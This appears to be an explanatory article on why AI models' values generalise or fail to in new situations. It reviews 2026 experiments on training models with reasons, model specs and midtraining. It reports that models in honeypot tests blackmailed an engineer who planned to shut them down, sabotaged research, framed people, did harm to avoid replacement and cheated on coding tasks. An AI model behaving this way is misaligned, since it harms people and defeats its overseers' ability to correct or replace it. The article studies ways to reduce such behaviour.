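A model can act on the wrong values in new settings because its training examples usually fit more than one value. Developers can't demonstrate the right behavior for every situation a model will meet, but they can give it more to learn from, such as the reasons behind the examples. In 2026 several AI companies published experiments on how well this works.

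### Reasons in the training data

Anthropic's work grew out of a failure it reported in 2025. Its own models, acting as agents in fictional dilemmas, sometimes did serious harm, such as blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in the safety training of the Claude 4 models. That training consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, while the agents in the dilemmas acted through tools such as email. The researchers think that in such unfamiliar cases a model falls back on the portrayals of AI in its original training text, many of which come from science fiction.

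The researchers measured the problem with three "honeypots", tests that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average. They then trained it on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas, but the rate fell only to 15%.

Next they generated new responses to such dilemmas, instructing the model to be open, respect rules and think carefully about its role. They removed these instructions before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets of transcripts, but in the second it was more likely to explain why misbehaving would be wrong.

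A further dataset contained no dilemmas for the AI at all. In these conversations a user asks for advice on a hard problem, such as whether software that defends a power grid should be able to act without human approval. The assistant gives a careful answer in line with Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Data size is in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

| Training data | Tokens | Average rate of misbehavior |
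|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data therefore worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size that resembled the tests. It also carried over better to a separate automated assessment, where the model trained on advice did best and training on dilemmas similar to the tests didn't reduce misbehavior. Anthropic had used those dilemmas to train a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

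Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their results are consistent with this, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of reasons. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote every answer to fit the constitution better. Without that step the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, although the original answers presumably gave reasons too. Giving just any reason is apparently not enough, and it is unclear what the rewriting added.

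### Explanations before examples

Developers can also teach the reasons separately, before a model sees any examples of the behavior they want. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, add a stage between a model's original training on general text and its fine-tuning. The method has three steps:

1. The developers write a "Model Spec", a document that describes how the model should behave and why.
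2. They generate many varied documents that discuss the spec, and train the model to predict their text.
3. They fine-tune the model on conversations in which an assistant behaves as the spec describes.

Li and colleagues first tried this on preferences about cheese. The fine-tuning conversations expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordable things, because they favor American things, or for no deeper reason. Li and colleagues wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about one of the specs, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations.

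The first copy went on to prefer cheaper items in art, transportation and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese data fitted both values equally well, so the difference must have come from the documents. Copies trained on the documents but not fine-tuned on the cheese data showed the values less strongly.

The researchers then tested two larger models as company email agents that discover they may be replaced and have a chance to prevent it by doing harm. Their spec explained, for example, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations, with the assistant's reasoning written out:

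| Model | Original rate of harmful actions | After fine-tuning only | After midtraining and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

With enough fine-tuning data, Qwen3 did about as well without midtraining, so in that model midtraining mainly saved data.

Li and colleagues also compared three specs built on the same five rules. One only stated the rules, one explained the values behind them, and one added more detailed rules to match the length of the explained version. Both additions reduced harmful actions, but they differed more in how often a model twisted its own safety rules to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5, this happened in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the extra rules and 2% with the explanations. So explanations have some advantage over added detail, though rules that cover more cases also help.

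Anthropic used a similar method on its own models. Kutasov and colleagues trained one model on documents about Anthropic's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, which reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training also rewarded harmless behavior, so it was not a severe test. The models still answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think. They had learned what the constitution says about Claude without fully applying it to themselves.

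### Where the effect faded

OpenAI had already published a much less encouraging result in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), which describes three versions of a model similar in size to o4-mini. One trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose good actions in fictional scenarios, another on the same number about AIs that choose bad actions, and the third skipped this stage. All three then learned to reason through mathematics, coding and similar problems, without any safety training.

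On multiple-choice questions close to the training documents, the model trained on documents about good AIs scored highest and the one trained on documents about bad AIs scored lowest, as expected. On most tests in ordinary conversation, those two scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third model. On agentic tests, such as coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, the three models' averages did not differ significantly.

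On one conversation test, the model trained on stories about bad AIs even behaved better than the one trained on stories about good AIs. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may have made AI misbehavior a more prominent topic for the models, so that they learned good behavior faster later. If so, the documents did more to introduce the topic than to teach the models a value.

The most obvious difference from the cheese and email experiments is that OpenAI's models weren't later trained on examples of the behavior described in the documents. Li and colleagues found that midtraining and fine-tuning together had a much larger effect than either alone. OpenAI tested something closer to midtraining alone, followed by a lot of training on unrelated tasks. Its documents also described fictional AIs in general, while those about a Model Spec described how the model itself should behave. The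 amount of text probably doesn't explain the difference in results, since OpenAI used about 340 million tokens and the email experiments needed only 41 million.

This can't be the full explanation, because Anthropic reduced misbehavior on its honeypots with only 14 million tokens of fictional stories, followed by fine-tuning on general conversations. The choice of test may account for some of the disagreement. Blackmail is one of Anthropic's three honeypots, and it was also one of the few tests on which OpenAI's model trained on good AIs clearly did better than the one trained on bad AIs. Midtraining would therefore have looked more promising in a test of blackmail alone than it did in OpenAI's full set of tests.

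A team at Google DeepMind tried both of Anthropic's approaches on Gemini 3 Flash in June 2026. Fine-tuning on conversations that showed good character traits improved results on all four of the team's safety tests, including one where the model acts as a therapist and must avoid endorsing a client's delusions. Midtraining helped on most of the tests, but only after weeks of failed attempts. The early midtrained models listed the traits better than before but did not reliably show them in conversation.

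### A few contrary examples

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) looked for the conditions under which midtraining stops working. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about clerks who follow a fair-minded charter, and others on documents about clerks who choose the cheapest crew. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest crew was also the right choice under the charter.

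When the researchers made the charter and the price conflict, models that had read about the charter obeyed it 90% of the time, and models that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This repeats the cheese result in a setting where a computer can determine which crew each rule selects.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the training examples, or 2%, with examples that favored the opposite rule. Obedience to the charter fell from 90% to 13%, and the profit model's preference for the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%. The charter model still knew the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before, even though it now rarely followed it in its choices.

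Such a reversal may be reasonable for a learner. Suppose the documents make a model 1,000 times as confident in the charter as in profit. Examples that fit both rules leave these odds unchanged, however many there are. If each contrary example is ten times as likely under the profit rule, the odds in favor of the charter after n of them are

1,000 / 10ⁿ

The odds are even after three examples and 1,000 to 1 against after six. Only the contrary examples showed which rule the trainers wanted, so a good learner should give them a lot of weight. This is dangerous because real training data contain contrary examples by accident, such as tasks that reward cheating or high customer ratings for flattery.

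Midtraining still gave some protection in the more realistic email tests. When Baines and colleagues repeated these tests on Qwen2.5 with 2% contrary examples, the midtrained model did harm in 31% of cases, compared with 65% for the model without midtraining. With 20% contrary examples, the midtrained model was as harmful as the original model before any of this training.

Explanations also carried over only partly to rules that the later examples didn't show. The charter had seven clauses, and fine-tuning demonstrated five of them. Midtraining raised obedience to the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model, but only from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. A second experiment used an invented programming language. The largest model had learned four of the language's rules from documents and used them 75% of the time. This fell to 50% after fine-tuning on examples of four different rules,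 so practice on part of a set of rules can weaken the rest.

The team also repeated the cheese experiment on six small models, as closely as the published materials allowed. Documents about American values can make a model more pro-American even if the cheese data do nothing, so they calculated the extra effect of having both:

extra effect = (both) − (cheese data only) − (documents only) + (neither)

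Suppose a model gives pro-American answers 40% of the time with neither kind of training, 45% with the cheese data, 60% with the documents and 65% with both. The extra effect is then 65 − 45 − 60 + 40 = 0, so the documents have not changed what the model learns from the cheese data. If the figure for both were 80%, the extra effect would be 15 points.

Six of the 12 extra effects measured were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five could have been due to chance. Llama, the model family used in the original experiment, showed the effect for American values but not for affordability. An explanation can therefore change what a model learns from later examples, but it doesn't do so reliably at this scale.

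### Covering more cases in advance

A more direct approach is to train the model on more of the situations it will be used in. Developers can add new kinds of decisions, such as whether to give a customer the satisfaction drug. They can also vary details that shouldn't affect the decision, such as the wording of the request or the tools available to the model.

There is some evidence for both. Training on a few levels with the coin elsewhere largely corrected the CoinRun agent's goal. Kutasov and colleagues varied irrelevant details in training conversations where users made harmful requests. They added descriptions of tools that the model never needed and made the instructions more varied. Claude then improved faster on the honeypots during training, although none of the added material resembled them. The gain was small but statistically significant.

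A wider training set can also introduce new patterns by accident. The Google DeepMind team wanted a model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so it wrote many examples of this. The model started asking for clarification all the time, even about "What is 1+1?". Each example was sensible, but together they fitted the simpler rule "always ask", much as Gopher had learned to ask unnecessary questions. The team now searches its data for patterns that appear too often.

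The more basic difficulty is that nobody has a list of the ways moral cases can differ, and new technology creates cases that no developer could have included. Someone also has to decide the right answer for every case that developers add. And once developers train a model on a difficult case, they can no longer use that case to test whether its values carry over. For example, training on the transcripts of similar dilemmas lowered the honeypot scores without improving behavior elsewhere.

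### Noticing that a case is new

Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, assumes that some important cases will always remain uncovered. He wants AI systems to extend their values deliberately, in three stages. The system first recognizes that a case is unfamiliar in a way that matters to its values. It then works out which concepts apply. Finally, it weighs those concepts to reach a decision, which it can revise after criticism or advice from people. He earlier called this "concept extrapolation".

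AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, gives the example of a system that earns rewards for pictures labeled "happy". In all its training pictures, smiling people have the word "happy" written across them and people who aren't smiling have the word "sad", so the system could be learning to recognize either faces or words. Later it is shown pictures of smiling people with "sad" written across them. An ordinary classifier would apply whichever rule it had learned. Armstrong wants the system to detect that the two features no longer match, produce both rules as candidates and find out which one people meant.

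New pictures can help even without labels. In another test, every labeled image has either a 0 above a 0 or a 1 above a 1. Hundreds of features would classify these images correctly, including any single curve of either digit. If the system then gets unlabeled images with a 0 above a 1, it can identify the top and bottom digits as the features to separate.

The same approach could handle the satisfaction drug. Unlabeled stories about drugs or flattery would include customers who are satisfied with things they would otherwise have refused, so the system could separate satisfaction from informed choice and ask a person which to follow. Ten answers could be enough to choose among 1,000 candidate rules, if each answer rules out half of those that remain.

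That calculation assumes the right rule is among the candidates. Armstrong expects it usually will be. If a system learns from videos of happy people, the rule that fits best is to produce more such videos. But he thinks a system with a good world model will also easily find the rule about actual happy people. He admits he hasn't proved this. The method also needs someone who can answer the questions, and people disagree about many of the cases where the answers would matter most.

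So far the evidence comes from images. In one test, all the photographs of tanks were taken on a cloudy day, and an algorithm called ACE separated "dark picture" from "picture of a tank". Armstrong points out that an ordinary image model could solve such a test if it had seen enough tanks and forests. His 2026 article is a research plan, and its benchmarks for moral concepts are still to come. He also expects success to make AI systems more capable in general, because a system that can extend values to new cases could extend other concepts in the same way.

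### Explanations and built-in assumptions

Training a model on explanations seems similar to limiting the network in the planetary-orbit experiments, because in both cases people supplied something that the examples lacked. The orbits fitted both Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force, and limiting the network to two past positions led it to represent the force. In the cheese experiment, the preferences fitted two values, and the documents largely determined which one the model learned.

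They supplied it in very different ways, though. The limit of two positions was part of the network's design, so no later example could remove it. An explanation is only more training text, and later text can outweigh it, as happened when the clerk stopped following its charter after just 164 contrary examples.

The model also has to extend the words of an explanation to new cases. "Respect informed choice" helps with the satisfaction drug only if the model applies "informed" sensibly to a customer whose judgment the drug has changed. This can go wrong, as it does when models twist their safety rules to justify harm. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, written descriptions were also a poor guide to how values generalize, and examples of behavior were a better one. An explanation probably works best with examples that show how to apply its words, which fits the finding that midtraining and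 fine-tuning are more effective together than separately.

The greatest difference is that physicists can test whether a network has learned the right force by comparing its predictions with measurements. The cheese method worked in much the same way for affordability as for American values, and the results don't show which value is better. The same is true of training a model to follow one moral theory, as in *MoralReason*. These methods give developers some control over which value a model extends, but developers still have to choose the value.

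Their choice may be too narrow even if the model learns it perfectly. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong counts the step from "all men are created equal" to votes for women as a successful extension of a moral idea, although it went against the writers' intentions. A model trained on the writers' explanation of the phrase would probably have learned to leave women out.
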